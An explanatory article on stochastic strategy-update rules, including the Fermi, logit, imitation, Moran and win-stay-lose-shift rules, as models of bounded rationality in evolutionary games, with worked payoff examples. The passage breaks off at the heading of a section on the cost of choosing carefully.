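# Stochastic strategy-update rules as models of bounded rationality in evolutionary games

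## What does bounded rationality mean in an evolutionary game?

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how strategies spread in a population whose members play a game repeatedly and occasionally change strategy. Players follow an update rule rather than calculating the best strategy. The rule gives the probability that a player who is revising switches from one strategy to another. A common rule is to copy someone who seems to be doing better. Players who copy sometimes pick up a worse strategy by mistake, and modellers control how often this happens with a parameter called noise.

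Bounded rationality is decision-making with limited information, foresight or computing power. The term alone doesn't specify how a player will behave, because reasoning can be imperfect in many ways. An update rule makes it precise by stating what the player does. In *Evolutionary games on graphs* (2007), the physicists György Szabó and Gábor Fáth collected the main rules then in use and wrote them in a common notation, representing players' mistakes as noise that a modeller can adjust.

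### Three games

A two-player game consists of a list of strategies for each player and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In the simplest games, both players have the same two strategies, cooperate and defect, and four numbers define the payoffs. If both cooperate, each gets R (the reward). If both defect, each gets P (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff).

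A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, if players may choose at random with fixed probabilities.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police hold two burglars separately and offer each the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves three years. If both stay silent, they serve one year each, and if both confess, they serve two years each. With silence as cooperation and payoffs measured as years of freedom out of three, the payoffs are T = 3 for confessing alone, R = 2 for mutual silence, P = 1 for mutual confession and S = 0 for staying silent alone. Confessing gains a year whatever the other burglar does, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess, although both would be better off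 if both stayed silent.

In the Snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Getting home is worth b to each, and clearing the snow costs c, which they split if both shovel. So R = b − c/2, S = b − c, T = b and P = 0. When b is larger than c, a driver does best to shovel if the other stays in the car and to stay in the car if the other shovels. When c is between b and 2b, neither driver wants to shovel alone, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

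The Stag Hunt comes from Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter's best reply is to do what the other does, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Both hunters do better if they hunt stag together, but one who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Example (R, S, T, P) | Outcome in a large population under deterministic dynamics |
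|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 2, 0, 3, 1 | Cooperators die out |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | 2, 1, 3, 0 (b = 3, c = 2) | Stable mixture, half of them cooperators |
| Stag Hunt | R > T, P > S, R > P | 5, 0, 3, 4 | All stag if more than two thirds hunt stag at the start, all hare if fewer do |

### The replicator equation

The last column of the table follows from one equation. Take a very large, well-mixed population, which means that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator then earns u(C) = Rx + S(1 − x) on average, and a defector earns u(D) = Tx + P(1 − x). The replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978, makes the share of each strategy grow in proportion to its payoff advantage over the population average. With two strategies it reduces to

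dx/dt = x(1 − x)[u(C) − u(D)].

For the burglars' payoffs, u(C) − u(D) = 2x − [3x + (1 − x)] = −1, whatever the value of x, so dx/dt = −x(1 − x). The ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) in every unit of time. A population that starts with 90 per cent cooperators has fewer than 6 per cent after five units. In the Snowdrift example, the payoff difference is 1 − 2x, which is positive when cooperators are in the minority and negative when they are in the majority, so the population settles at one half. In the Stag Hunt, the difference is 6x − 4, which is negative when x is below two thirds and positive when it is above, so the population moves away from that balance point.

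Stable rest points of this equation are always Nash equilibria, and a strict Nash equilibrium (one where any change of strategy by a single player lowers that player's payoff) always attracts populations that start close to it. But some rest points are not Nash equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population made up only of cooperators does not change, since x(1 − x) is zero there, even though any player would do better by defecting. The equation cannot introduce a strategy that is absent from the population, so no first defector appears.

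In *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, Arne Traulsen and Christoph Hauert (2008) interpret the equation in two ways. In the biological interpretation, payoff is reproductive success, genes fix each individual's strategy, and strategies spread because their carriers leave more offspring. In the cultural interpretation, people copy those who do better, with a probability proportional to the gain they can expect. Both processes produce the same curve, so we cannot tell from the curve alone which one produced it.

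The replicator equation is deterministic, so two populations that start from the same x follow the same path. This makes it a useful benchmark. If a noisy update rule leads to more cooperation than the equation predicts, or to a different equilibrium, the cause must be something the equation leaves out: players' mistakes, the finite size of the population, the pattern of who meets whom, or the ability to try strategies that nobody is using.

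### Why bounded rationality needs a dynamic

Classical game theorists had little use for equations of this kind. They assumed that players know their own options and payoffs and everyone else's, and can work out the best way to play any game, however complicated, instantly and without effort. They also assumed common knowledge of rationality, meaning that all players are rational, all know that all are, all know that all know, and so on. Such players can deduce the equilibrium before the first move, so how they might reach it over time doesn't matter. Szabó and Fáth point out that even fictitious play, a 1951 procedure in which each player responds to the other's past moves, served classical theorists only as a technical aid for finding the equilibrium.

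Szabó and Fáth's second observation is that the usual minimal definition of rationality is negative. It only rules out strategies that do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. This eliminates cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, leaving only defection, but eliminates neither strategy in the Stag Hunt. Bounded rationality can only be defined positively. The modeller has to state how much of the past a player remembers, how far ahead she looks, which strategies she considers and how she moves to a more successful one. Szabó and Fáth call bounded rationality "inseparable from dynamics" because each of these statements describes how one moment leads to the next.

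The second half of this argument seems right almost by definition. The first half, that perfect rationality needs no dynamics, is convincing only when the game has a single equilibrium. Two perfectly rational hunters who cannot talk to each other can deduce that stag–stag and hare–hare are both equilibria and still not know which to play. Theorists have proposed further criteria for choosing, but these disagree. Stag–stag is better for both players, but hare is safer, because against a partner who picks at random its average payoff in the example above is 3.5, compared with 2.5 for stag. So a dynamic process would be useful to rational players too, if only for predicting where they are likely to end up.

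Szabó and Fáth in effect concede this, since they say evolutionary game theory fills three gaps in classical theory and list the choice among several equilibria as one of them. The other two are the neglect of bounded rationality and the absence of dynamics.

Part of the case for dropping the assumption of perfect rationality comes from laboratory experiments. If two rational players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma a known number of times, they defect in the last round because there is no future to protect. They can foresee this in the round before, so they defect there as well, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. But people in experiments often cooperate, especially while the end is still far off.

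Szabó and Fáth list explanations for such results other than bounded rationality. Players may care about each other's payoffs, in which case the experimenter has misdescribed the game. They may treat the session as part of ordinary life, where reputation matters. Or they may be fully rational but unsure whether their partner is. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that this uncertainty alone can sustain cooperation in a long enough game, because a rational player benefits from being taken for a cooperative one. A high rate of cooperation is therefore weak evidence of how people reason. Data on how they revise their choices from one round to the next would be more direct evidence.

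Traulsen and Hauert reach a similar starting point by a different argument. Full rationality, they argue, is hard to imagine even between two people, because A must think about B, who is thinking about A, who is thinking about B. They describe two ways to avoid this problem. Economists took account of the cost of gathering and processing information, which gives bounded rationality. In the 1970s, the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price dropped reasoning altogether and let natural selection determine which strategies spread. Szabó and Fáth treat both approaches as bounded rationality, which they call a natural concept for animals, whose strategies are mostly in their genes. That stretches the term, since a bacterium, for example, doesn't reason at all. Combining the two is harmless when the question is only how strategies spread, because reproduction and imitation can follow the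 same mathematics. It matters more when someone treats the noise in a model as a measure of human error.

A drawback of a positive definition is that someone has to choose it, because there are countless ways to be boundedly rational but only one way (or nearly one) to be perfectly rational. Szabó and Fáth write that "no general law of nature" dictates the rules, which they regard as simplified descriptions of deeper psychological mechanisms, to be chosen to suit the problem. Any result about boundedly rational players is therefore primarily a result about players who follow one particular rule.

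### The 2007 review and its best-known rule

*Evolutionary games on graphs*, a tutorial for physicists published in *Physics Reports* in July 2007, brings together rules already devised by biologists, economists and physicists, and proposes no new model of behaviour. Szabó and Fáth wrote each rule as a transition rate, which is the probability per unit of time that a player with strategy s changes to strategy s′, given what the other players are doing and earning. Random mutation, imitation, biological reproduction, best response and switching strategy after a poor result can all be written this way.

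The common notation makes it easy to see which rules let a player adopt a strategy that nobody else is using. It also allows a modeller to derive the equation for a large population from individual behaviour. For example, copying in proportion to the payoff gain leads to the replicator equation. However, Szabó and Fáth consider a fairly narrow range of players. Everyone in a population normally follows the same rule and takes only the current state into account.

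The review's main theme is the effect of who meets whom, rather than bounded rationality. Most of the later chapters replace the well-mixed population with a network, where each player plays only with a fixed set of neighbours and usually copies only from them. The patterns on a network can also be quite different depending on when players revise. In simultaneous updating, all players revise at once, as in species with distinct seasonal generations. In one-at-a-time updating, which Szabó and Fáth think is more realistic for many social systems, a single randomly chosen player revises and the others see the result before they move.

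The best-known rule in the review is the Fermi rule. A player picks another player at random and copies that player's strategy with a probability that rises smoothly from near 0, when the other's payoff is much lower, to near 1, when it is much higher. A larger noise parameter K makes the rise more gradual. The rule is named after a function in statistical physics that has the same shape.

One ancestor of the rule comes from economics. In 1993 Lawrence Blume published an article in *Games and Economic Behavior* about players on a lattice, a regular grid on which each player has a few neighbours. He returned to the model that year in a working paper, *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (1993). Each player has an "alarm clock" that rings at random moments. When it rings, she picks the strategy with the highest payoff against what her neighbours are doing now, without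 considering how they may respond later. Blume calls this behaviour boundedly rational "in several different ways", even when players make no mistakes. He also lists the usual reasons for adding randomness: turnover among players with different leanings, bounded rationality in a fixed group, and experiments by players who are still learning. Szabó and Fáth credit the journal article for the logit rule, under which a player compares all her own strategies and usually, but not always, chooses the best.

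Five years later, György Szabó and Csaba Tőke introduced the copying version in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (1998). They started from work by Martin Nowak, Robert May and others, whose original model had every player adopt the most successful strategy in the neighbourhood. Szabó and Tőke had the player look at one random neighbour instead, which they said takes less intelligence, and added K "to permit irrational choices". They kept Nowak and May's payoffs, R = 1, P = S = 0 and T above 1. Physicists call this the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who faces a defector earns nothing whether they cooperate or defect. In a well-mixed population the payoff difference is then −(T − 1)x, so the replicator equation still drives cooperators out, but more and more slowly as they become rare.

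Szabó and Tőke acknowledged that they also chose the rule because it suited an approximation technique they wanted to use. Their paper was not about psychology, and they offered no evidence that people copy one another according to this particular curve. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on hierarchical lattices* (2004), a physics paper that Szabó co-wrote, cites both Blume's article and the 1998 paper. The two rules look similar, but a player who follows Blume's rule considers what she herself would earn by switching, while a player who follows the Fermi rule considers what somebody else is earning now. These two amounts can differ on a network, where neighbours face different surroundings.

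Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, in *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), attribute the Fermi rule's wide use to its ease of analysis. It is still widely used. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) describes it as a "commonly employed" method, and *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks* (2026) applies it to networks of a thousand players. That study uses K = 0.1, one of the values that Szabó and Tőke tried in 1998, but all its players revise at once.

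## Which update rules are there, and what does each assume about the player?

A player who revises her strategy needs some information, uses it to choose a strategy, and may make a mistake. The rules in Szabó and Fáth's catalogue make very different assumptions about each of these steps. The differences are easiest to see when we apply the rules to one case.

In a Snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 2 on a square lattice, each player plays four neighbours and adds up the payoffs. If one player shovels and everyone else stays in the car, she earns S = 1 from each neighbour, or 4 in all, while each neighbour earns T = 3 from her and nothing from anyone else. Copying a neighbour would therefore be a mistake, and how often she makes it depends on the update rule. In the formulas, u is the payoff of the player who is revising and u′ is the payoff she compares it with.

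Exploration assumes the least about the player, who doesn't need to observe or compute anything. She switches from strategy s to strategy s′ with a fixed probability c(s, s′), regardless of anyone's payoff. Biologists call this mutation, and economists call it experimentation. A population that only explored would change strategies at random, so modellers usually add a little exploration to another rule. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, for example, a revising player switches to each strategy at random with a probability between 0.001 and 0.1, and otherwise follows the main rule.

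### Copying one other player

Under imitate-if-better, the player picks another player at random (on a network, a random neighbour) and copies that player's strategy if u′ is larger than u; otherwise she keeps her own. She has to see the other player's strategy and payoff and judge which payoff is larger. The shoveller never copies her neighbours, while a neighbour who picks the shoveller always copies her, and would still always do so if the shoveller had earned 3.01.

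Szabó and Fáth call a rule payoff-monotone if it never replaces a strategy with one that has a lower payoff. Imitate-if-better has this property, although it still involves chance because the player looks at a random person at a random moment. In *Universality of weak selection* (2010), Wu, Altrock and colleagues describe processes of this kind as stochastic in time but deterministic in direction. We cannot predict when the next switch will happen, but we can predict its direction if all players using the same strategy get the same payoff.

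Proportional imitation makes the size of the gap matter. The player again looks at one other person, and copies with probability

(u′ − u)/(ω − α) if u′ is larger than u, and 0 otherwise,

where α is the lowest possible payoff and ω the highest. On the lattice, payoffs run from 0 to 12, so a neighbour who looks at the shoveller copies her with probability 1/12, or about 0.08. The shoveller still never copies anyone.

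Most of the rules in the catalogue are plausible guesses about behaviour, but the economist Karl Schlag derived proportional imitation from a requirement on expected payoffs. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1996), he considered a player who repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain payoffs. After each round she sees what one other player did and earned, and she forgets everything that happened earlier. Schlag looked for rules that never lower her expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the probabilities of each action's payoffs.

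Very few rules pass this test. The player can only switch to an action that she has just seen the other player use, because any other action might always give the worst possible payoff. When two players with different actions observe each other, the difference between their probabilities of switching has to be proportional to the difference between their payoffs. This is because the player wants the action with the higher average payoff but sees only single results. With a linear rule, good and bad luck cancel out on average, and the net movement is always towards the better action. Since probabilities can't exceed 1, the slope can't exceed 1/(ω − α), so the player has to know the range of payoffs, from α to ω, in advance. The steepest permitted slope gives the fastest improvement.

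Imitate-if-better fails Schlag's test. Suppose a safe action always pays 3, and a risky one pays 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4. A safe player who observes a risky one switches if she sees a 10, which happens with probability 0.4. A risky player who observes a safe one switches if she has just earned nothing, which happens with probability 0.6. More players therefore leave the better action than join it, and Schlag shows that in a very large population everyone ends up with the worse one. Under proportional imitation, the probabilities are 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for joining the risky action and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for leaving it, so the population moves toward the better action.

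A rule can be payoff-monotone for the payoffs that players see and still lead them to the option with the lower average payoff. Loginov (2019), in *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics*, finds the same problem in games, where luck comes from which opponent a player meets. If players copy whoever had the better result in a single encounter, the population doesn't always move towards the strategies with higher expected payoffs. It still abandons any pure strategy that does worse than another pure strategy against every opponent.

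Schlag also describes a rule under which the player ignores the other person's payoff and copies with probability (ω − u)/(ω − α), so she is more likely to copy when her own payoff u is low. With payoffs between 0 and 10, a player earning 4 would copy one earning 3 with probability 0.6. Safe players now switch to the risky action with probability 0.7 and risky players leave it with probability 0.6, so the net movement is 0.1, the same as under proportional imitation. Schlag prefers proportional imitation because it achieves the same improvement with less switching. But his result means that players who sometimes copy a worse-off person are not necessarily learning badly.

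Under the Fermi rule the player makes the same observation, one other person's strategy and payoff, and copies with probability

1/(1 + exp[(u − u′)/K]).

She doesn't need to know the range of payoffs. The error enters in the decision to copy, and its size depends on K.

| Rule | Player earning 4 copies player earning 3 | Player earning 3 copies player earning 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate-if-better | 0 | 1 |
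| Proportional imitation (payoffs from 0 to 12) | 0 | 0.08 |
| Fermi rule, K = 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |
| Fermi rule, K = 0.4 | 0.076 | 0.924 |
| Fermi rule, K = 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Fermi rule, K = 10 | 0.475 | 0.525 |

The shoveller makes the mistake about once in 22,000 opportunities at K = 0.1, about once in 13 at K = 0.4, and almost half the time at K = 10. She is also less likely to make a mistake that would lower her payoff more. If her neighbours had earned 2 instead of 3, she would copy them with probability 0.007 at K = 0.4, about a tenth as often. An exploring player, by contrast, is as likely to make a mistake that loses a lot of payoff as one that loses a little.

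In the Fermi rule, only the ratio of the payoff difference to K matters, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving K. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez point out that imitate-the-best, proportional imitation and best response don't have this sensitivity to payoff scale, at least on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. The Fermi rule's sensitivity is easy to overlook. A modeller who averages payoffs over four neighbours instead of adding them has in effect made K four times larger, so we can conclude little from a value such as K = 0.1 until we know the payoffs.

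The Fermi curve is one choice among many. Traulsen and Hauert also give a straight-line version, in which the probability of copying is one half when the payoffs are equal and changes in proportion to the difference. Wu and colleagues allow any function that doesn't fall as the other player's advantage rises, including one that makes players reluctant to change strategy. For instance, adding 2 to the exponent in the Fermi formula lowers the probability of copying an equally successful player from 0.5 to 0.12.

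The errors in this rule are only part of the player's bounded rationality, although many modellers equate the two. *Payoff-Driven Coevolution and Oscillatory Dynamics in Hypergraph* (2026), which uses the Fermi rule, attributes the occasional copying of lower-paid strategies to "bounded rationality and noise in decision-making". As K approaches zero, these errors disappear and the Fermi rule becomes imitate-if-better (apart from ties), but the player is still far from perfectly rational. She looks at only one other person, doesn't ask why that person did well, and never considers a strategy she hasn't seen.

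### Copying from a whole neighbourhood

A player might instead look at all her neighbours at once. Martin Nowak and colleagues used a rule of this kind in 1994. The player adds up the payoffs of everyone in the neighbourhood who uses a given strategy, herself included, after raising each payoff to a power k. She then adopts the strategy with probability

(sum of payoffs^k among players who use it)/(sum of payoffs^k among all players in the neighbourhood).

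With k = 1, the shoveller copies one of her four neighbours or keeps her own strategy, with probabilities proportional to payoff. Her payoff is 4 and each neighbour's is 3, so she gives up shovelling with probability 12/16 = 0.75. With k = 10, the probability falls to 0.18. As k grows without limit, it approaches 0 and the rule becomes imitate-the-best, the deterministic rule in Nowak and May's original lattice model.

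Under this rule, a strategy that does better on average in the neighbourhood is more likely to be copied when equal numbers of neighbours use each strategy, but not in general. Szabó and Fáth state the claim without this condition. In this neighbourhood, shovelling has an average payoff of 4 and not shovelling has 3, yet the shoveller has a three-in-four chance of giving up when k = 1 because she is outnumbered. Part of what looks like error here is therefore a tendency to copy the majority.

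Models also differ in whom the player looks at. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez describe a version of proportional imitation in which the player checks all her neighbours at once, which makes a switch more likely. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026) covers populations in which people interact in groups, and sorts imitation rules by how many of her groups a player samples and how many members she consults in each.

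The Moran process comes from population genetics and involves no decision by the player. At each step, one individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and the offspring replaces an individual chosen at random. Traulsen and Hauert define fitness as 1 − w + wπ, where π is the payoff from the game and w, the intensity of selection, runs from 0 (payoffs don't matter) to 1 (fitness equals payoff). Fitness can't be negative, which limits w in games with negative payoffs. Defining fitness as exp(wπ) instead avoids that limit.

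Szabó and Fáth treat the Moran process as a kind of imitation, because the result is the same as if the replaced individual had taken over the parent's strategy. In a well-mixed population, she switches to strategy s′ at a rate proportional to

(share of players who use s′) × (fitness of s′)/(average fitness).

Read this way, the rule is an odd sort of imitation. The player would need to know everyone's fitness to draw a strategy with the right probabilities, and the "error" is the randomness of that draw. Even a high payoff wouldn't protect her current strategy. As *The Cooperation Ceiling* points out, she has to accept whichever strategy is drawn, as offspring can't choose their parents.

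On a network, a common version of the process restricts the draw to the neighbourhood. When fitness equals payoff, this is the lottery-ticket rule with k = 1. If w is only 0.1, the shoveller has a fitness of 1.3 and each neighbour 1.2, so she gives up with probability 0.79, close to the 0.8 that a headcount alone would give. Adding the same amount to everyone's payoff weakens selection in much the same way as a small w, but has no effect under the Fermi rule.

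### Choosing among one's own options

Blume's players follow the best-response rule when they make no mistakes. A player works out what each of her strategies would earn against her neighbours' current ones and adopts the one that would earn the most, choosing at random if several tie. The shoveller would earn nothing if she stopped, so she keeps shovelling. A neighbour who earns 3 would earn 5 if she shovelled (R = 2 from the shoveller and S = 1 from each of three others), so she starts.

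The player makes no mistakes in this calculation, but she assumes that nobody else will change. If the shoveller and her four neighbours all revise at once, she keeps shovelling and they all start too. She then earns 8, when stopping would have earned her 12. Szabó and Fáth say that best response takes more cognitive ability than imitation, since the player has to know the distribution of the others' strategies and all of her own options. *Equilibria, information and frustration in heterogeneous network games with conflicting preferences* (2017) agrees and calls imitation a much more realistic model of how people decide.

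This seems right for complicated games, where nobody could list all the options. It is less clear for a game with two strategies and a payoff table that everyone has read. There, best response takes only a little arithmetic and doesn't require knowing what anyone else earned. Imitation does require this, and in real life other people's earnings are often private.

Szabó and Fáth mention several ways to weaken the assumptions. In fictitious play, the player responds to how often she has met each strategy in earlier rounds, so she needs a memory but doesn't have to observe the whole neighbourhood. In better response, she looks for an improvement only within a limited set of options. If strategies are quantities, such as how much to contribute, she might take a small step in the direction that raises her payoff.

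The logit rule keeps the full calculation and adds errors to the choice. The player adopts strategy s with probability

exp[u(s)/K] / (sum of exp[u(s″)/K] over all her strategies s″),

where u(s) is what she would earn by playing s while everyone else stays the same. As K approaches zero, this becomes best response. When K is very large, she is about equally likely to choose any strategy. The shoveller compares 4 with 0, so she stops with probability 0.018 at K = 1 and 0.00005 at K = 0.4.

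Introspection dynamics, a close relative of the logit rule, has become common in recent work, including *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025). The player picks one alternative to her current strategy, works out what it would have earned her, and switches with a probability given by the Fermi curve. With two strategies, this is the logit rule written differently, but with more than two it requires less of the player because she evaluates only one alternative at a time.

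### Judging by one's own results

Win-stay-lose-shift uses only the player's own payoff, so it suits players who can't see anyone else's payoff and perhaps don't know the game. The player changes strategy if her latest payoff is below her aspiration level, a, and otherwise keeps her current one.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an aspiration level between P and R gives a strategy called Pavlov. With the burglars' payoffs, a player is content with 3 or 2 and switches after 1 or 0. Suppose two such players have been cooperating and one defects by mistake. She earns 3 and continues to defect. Her partner earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation and stay there, earning 2. Szabó and Fáth note that Pavlov beats tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then repeat the partner's last move) when players make mistakes. After a single mistake, two tit-for-tat players would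 keep taking turns defecting.

The rule as stated contains no random error, but the aspiration level can be too high or too low. A player who aspires to more than the game's highest payoff will keep changing strategy forever, while one who aspires to too little will keep any strategy she starts with. Modellers can let the level change with experience. Under a variant called Yesterday, for example, the player repeats her action as long as she did at least as well as in the previous round.

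Modellers can also add noise. *The Cooperation Ceiling* analyses aspiration dynamics in which the player switches with probability 1/(1 + exp[(u − a)/K]). This is the Fermi curve again, but the player compares her payoff u with a target a instead of with another person's payoff.

### Two ways to classify the rules

Szabó and Fáth divide rules by where new strategies can come from. Under an imitation rule, a player can adopt only a strategy that someone else is already using. Innovative rules, such as exploration, best response and logit, can introduce a strategy that nobody is using. Win-stay-lose-shift can be either, depending on whether a dissatisfied player picks her new strategy from her own list or copies it from a neighbour.

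Once everyone in a finite population uses the same strategy, an imitation rule cannot produce any further change, because there is no other strategy to copy. This is called an absorbing state. *Stochastic win-stay-lose-shift strategy with dynamic aspirations in evolutionary social dilemmas* (2016) compares it with biology, where extinct species do not reappear without mutation. Even a small amount of exploration removes the absorbing states, so an imitation rule with exploration is, strictly speaking, an innovative rule.

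Economists make a similar distinction but call update rules revision protocols, as William Sandholm does in his encyclopedia article *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009). In the simulation program *Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics in 1 population*, users choose between imitative protocols, in which a player considers other agents, and direct protocols, in which she considers strategies. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that most theoretical work is still about imitation, but cites evidence that imitation alone leaves up to 38 per cent of strategy changes unexplained.

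Both sides of this division include rules that are payoff-monotone and rules that are not. Imitate-if-better and best response are payoff-monotone, but their noisy versions, the Fermi and logit rules, are not. In the table, "yes" means that the player never moves to a strategy with a lower payoff, judged by the payoffs she compares.

| Rule | What the player observes | What she computes | Where error enters | Imitative or innovative | Payoff-monotone? |
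|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Nothing | Nothing | Every switch ignores payoffs | Innovative | No |
| Imitate-if-better | Own payoff; one other player's strategy and payoff | Which payoff is larger | Only through lucky or unlucky payoffs | Imitative | Yes |
| Proportional imitation | The same, plus the lowest and highest possible payoffs | The gap as a share of the range | Only through lucky or unlucky payoffs | Imitative | Yes |
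| Fermi | Own payoff; one other player's strategy and payoff | The gap between the payoffs | The decision to copy (noise K) | Imitative | No |
| Payoff-weighted copying | Strategies and payoffs of the whole neighbourhood | Each strategy's share of payoffs^k | The draw, less so as k grows | Imitative | No |
| Imitate-the-best | Strategies and payoffs of the whole neighbourhood | Which payoff is highest | Only through lucky or unlucky payoffs | Imitative | Yes |
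| Moran process | Nothing (as reproduction); everyone's fitness (as imitation) | Nothing, or each strategy's share of total fitness | The draw of the parent | Imitative | No |
| Best response | The others' strategies; her own options and their payoffs | What each option would earn | Nowhere, if the others stay the same | Innovative | Yes |
| Logit | The others' strategies; her own options and their payoffs | What each option would earn | The choice among options (noise K) | Innovative | No |
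| Win-stay-lose-shift | Own payoff | Whether it reaches the aspiration level | A badly chosen aspiration level | Either | No |

### Why the Fermi and logit rules lead to different behaviour

When a player has only two strategies, the logit formula reduces to the Fermi formula. Dividing the top and bottom by the exponential for the new strategy gives a switching probability of 1/(1 + exp[(u − u′)/K]). The rules differ only in u′, which is another player's payoff in the Fermi rule and the player's own prospective payoff in the logit rule.

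In a very large, well-mixed population the two amounts are the same, because everyone faces the same mixture of opponents. Another player's payoff is then a reliable guide to what her strategy would earn anyone else. On a network it can be a poor guide. For example, in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.2 on a square lattice, a defector with one cooperating neighbour and three defecting ones earns 1.2. If the cooperating neighbour's three other neighbours all cooperate, that neighbour earns 3.

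If the defector looks at this neighbour under the Fermi rule with K = 0.4, she compares her payoff of 1.2 with the neighbour's 3 and switches to cooperation with probability 0.99. Under the logit rule, she compares 1.2 with the 1 she would earn by cooperating, since she has only one cooperating neighbour, and switches with probability 0.38. As the noise falls, these probabilities approach 1 and 0 respectively. Even an imitator who compares payoffs without error will therefore earn less here, at least at first, because she copies the neighbour's strategy but not the surroundings that made it successful.

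The rules also differ when a strategy has died out. In a population of burglars who all confess, a player under the Fermi rule has no silent neighbour to copy, so she keeps confessing forever. Under the logit rule, she compares her payoff of 1 for confessing with the 0 she would get for staying silent, and at K = 0.4 she tries silence with probability 0.076. *Role-separating ordering in social dilemmas controlled by topological frustration* (2017) describes a logit player as asking herself what she would gain by changing strategy, even when no neighbour plays differently, and reports that the logit rule gives very different results from imitation.

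The logit and Fermi rules differ even without a network, as in a public goods game. Four players each decide whether to put 1 into a pot, which is multiplied by six and shared equally among all four. If two of them contribute, each share is 3, so the contributors are left with 2 and the other two have 3. If one of the non-contributors joined in, each share would rise to 4.5, and she would have 3.5 after contributing. With K = 1, she contributes with probability 0.62 under the logit rule, because 3.5 is more than the 3 she has now. Under the Fermi rule, if she looks at a contributor, she copies with probability only 0.27, because she compares the contributor's 2 with her own 3 and leaves out the return on her own contribution.

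*The Cooperation Ceiling* proves a general limit on cooperation under rules by which players compare themselves only with one another, such as the Fermi rule and the Moran process. If exploration favours neither strategy and every defector always earns more than every cooperator, cooperators can't make up more than half of the population on average in the long run. This holds even if each player would gain by cooperating. The paper also reports calculations for the Fermi rule and introspection dynamics, with 28,000 parameter combinations for each. Cooperation never exceeded one half under the Fermi rule, but under introspection dynamics it did in 90 per cent of the cases in which players gained by contributing. The other 10 per cent probably arose because one in ten of the noise settings made every choice a coin toss.

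Players who examine their own options aren't necessarily more generous. In the example, a player gets back more than she contributes, so there is no real dilemma, and the imitators are missing an opportunity. When contributing costs a player more than she gets back, introspection dynamics never produced a majority of cooperators either.

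## What does the noise parameter stand for?

In the Fermi and logit rules, a larger K makes a player's choices depend less on payoffs, but the formulas don't specify why. For the logit rule, Szabó and Fáth mention three possible reasons: the player may make mistakes when she compares her options, she may choose perfectly but care about something the modeller can't see, or she may find that learning each option's exact payoff takes too much effort. *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas* (2009) gives a longer list, including fluctuating payoffs, errors of perception, emotions and free will.

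Several of these interpretations lead to the same formula, even though they describe very different people, some of whom are not boundedly rational.

### Hidden tastes

Psychologists developed models of random choice to explain experiments on perception. People who have to name the brighter of two lights seldom err when one is much brighter, but do little better than chance when the two are almost equal. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, explain the usual model, in which each light's perceived brightness is its true brightness plus a random error, and the person names the light that seems brighter. Economists use the same model for payoffs, where the random term can represent either an error or a real preference, such as altruism or envy, that the payoff table leaves out.

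Suppose a player gets u(s) from strategy s plus a hidden amount ε(s), drawn independently for each strategy, and picks the strategy with the highest total. The hidden amounts follow the Gumbel (extreme-value) distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which ε is at most x with probability exp[−exp(−x/K)]. Its standard deviation is about 1.28K, so when K = 0.4 the hidden amounts typically vary by about half a unit of payoff. Let a(s) = exp[u(s)/K], and let A be the sum of a(s) over all strategies. The logit formula then follows in four steps.

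1. The total for strategy s is at most v with probability exp[−a(s)e^(−v/K)].
2. Because the hidden amounts are independent, we can multiply these probabilities. All the other strategies have totals below v with probability exp[−(A − a(s))e^(−v/K)].
3. The probability density of the total for s at v is the derivative of the expression in step 1, which is (a(s)/K)e^(−v/K) exp[−a(s)e^(−v/K)].
4. Multiplying the results of steps 2 and 3 gives (a(s)/K)e^(−v/K) exp[−Ae^(−v/K)]. To get the probability that s wins, we integrate this over all v. With y = e^(−v/K), the integral becomes that of a(s)exp(−Ay) from y = 0 to infinity, which is a(s)/A.

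The exact shape of the curve depends on the Gumbel assumption. If the difference between two hidden amounts were instead equally likely to take any value in a range around zero, the curve would be a straight line with flat ends.

No player in this derivation makes a mistake. Under the logit rule with K = 0.4, a burglar whose partner confesses stays silent with probability 0.076. On this reading, about one burglar in thirteen dislikes informing on a partner enough to accept an extra year in prison. A logit curve that fits people's choices is therefore not, by itself, evidence of bounded rationality.

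Tastes are a less convincing explanation when the same person keeps changing her mind. If the hidden amounts are stable, a burglar who stays silent today will stay silent tomorrow in the same situation. But in an evolutionary model with the logit rule, each player chooses afresh at every revision, so the hidden amounts have to change each time, which moods might do but principles probably wouldn't. Watching one person face the same choice repeatedly would help to separate stable tastes from errors, though not moods from errors.

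### The cost of choosing carefully

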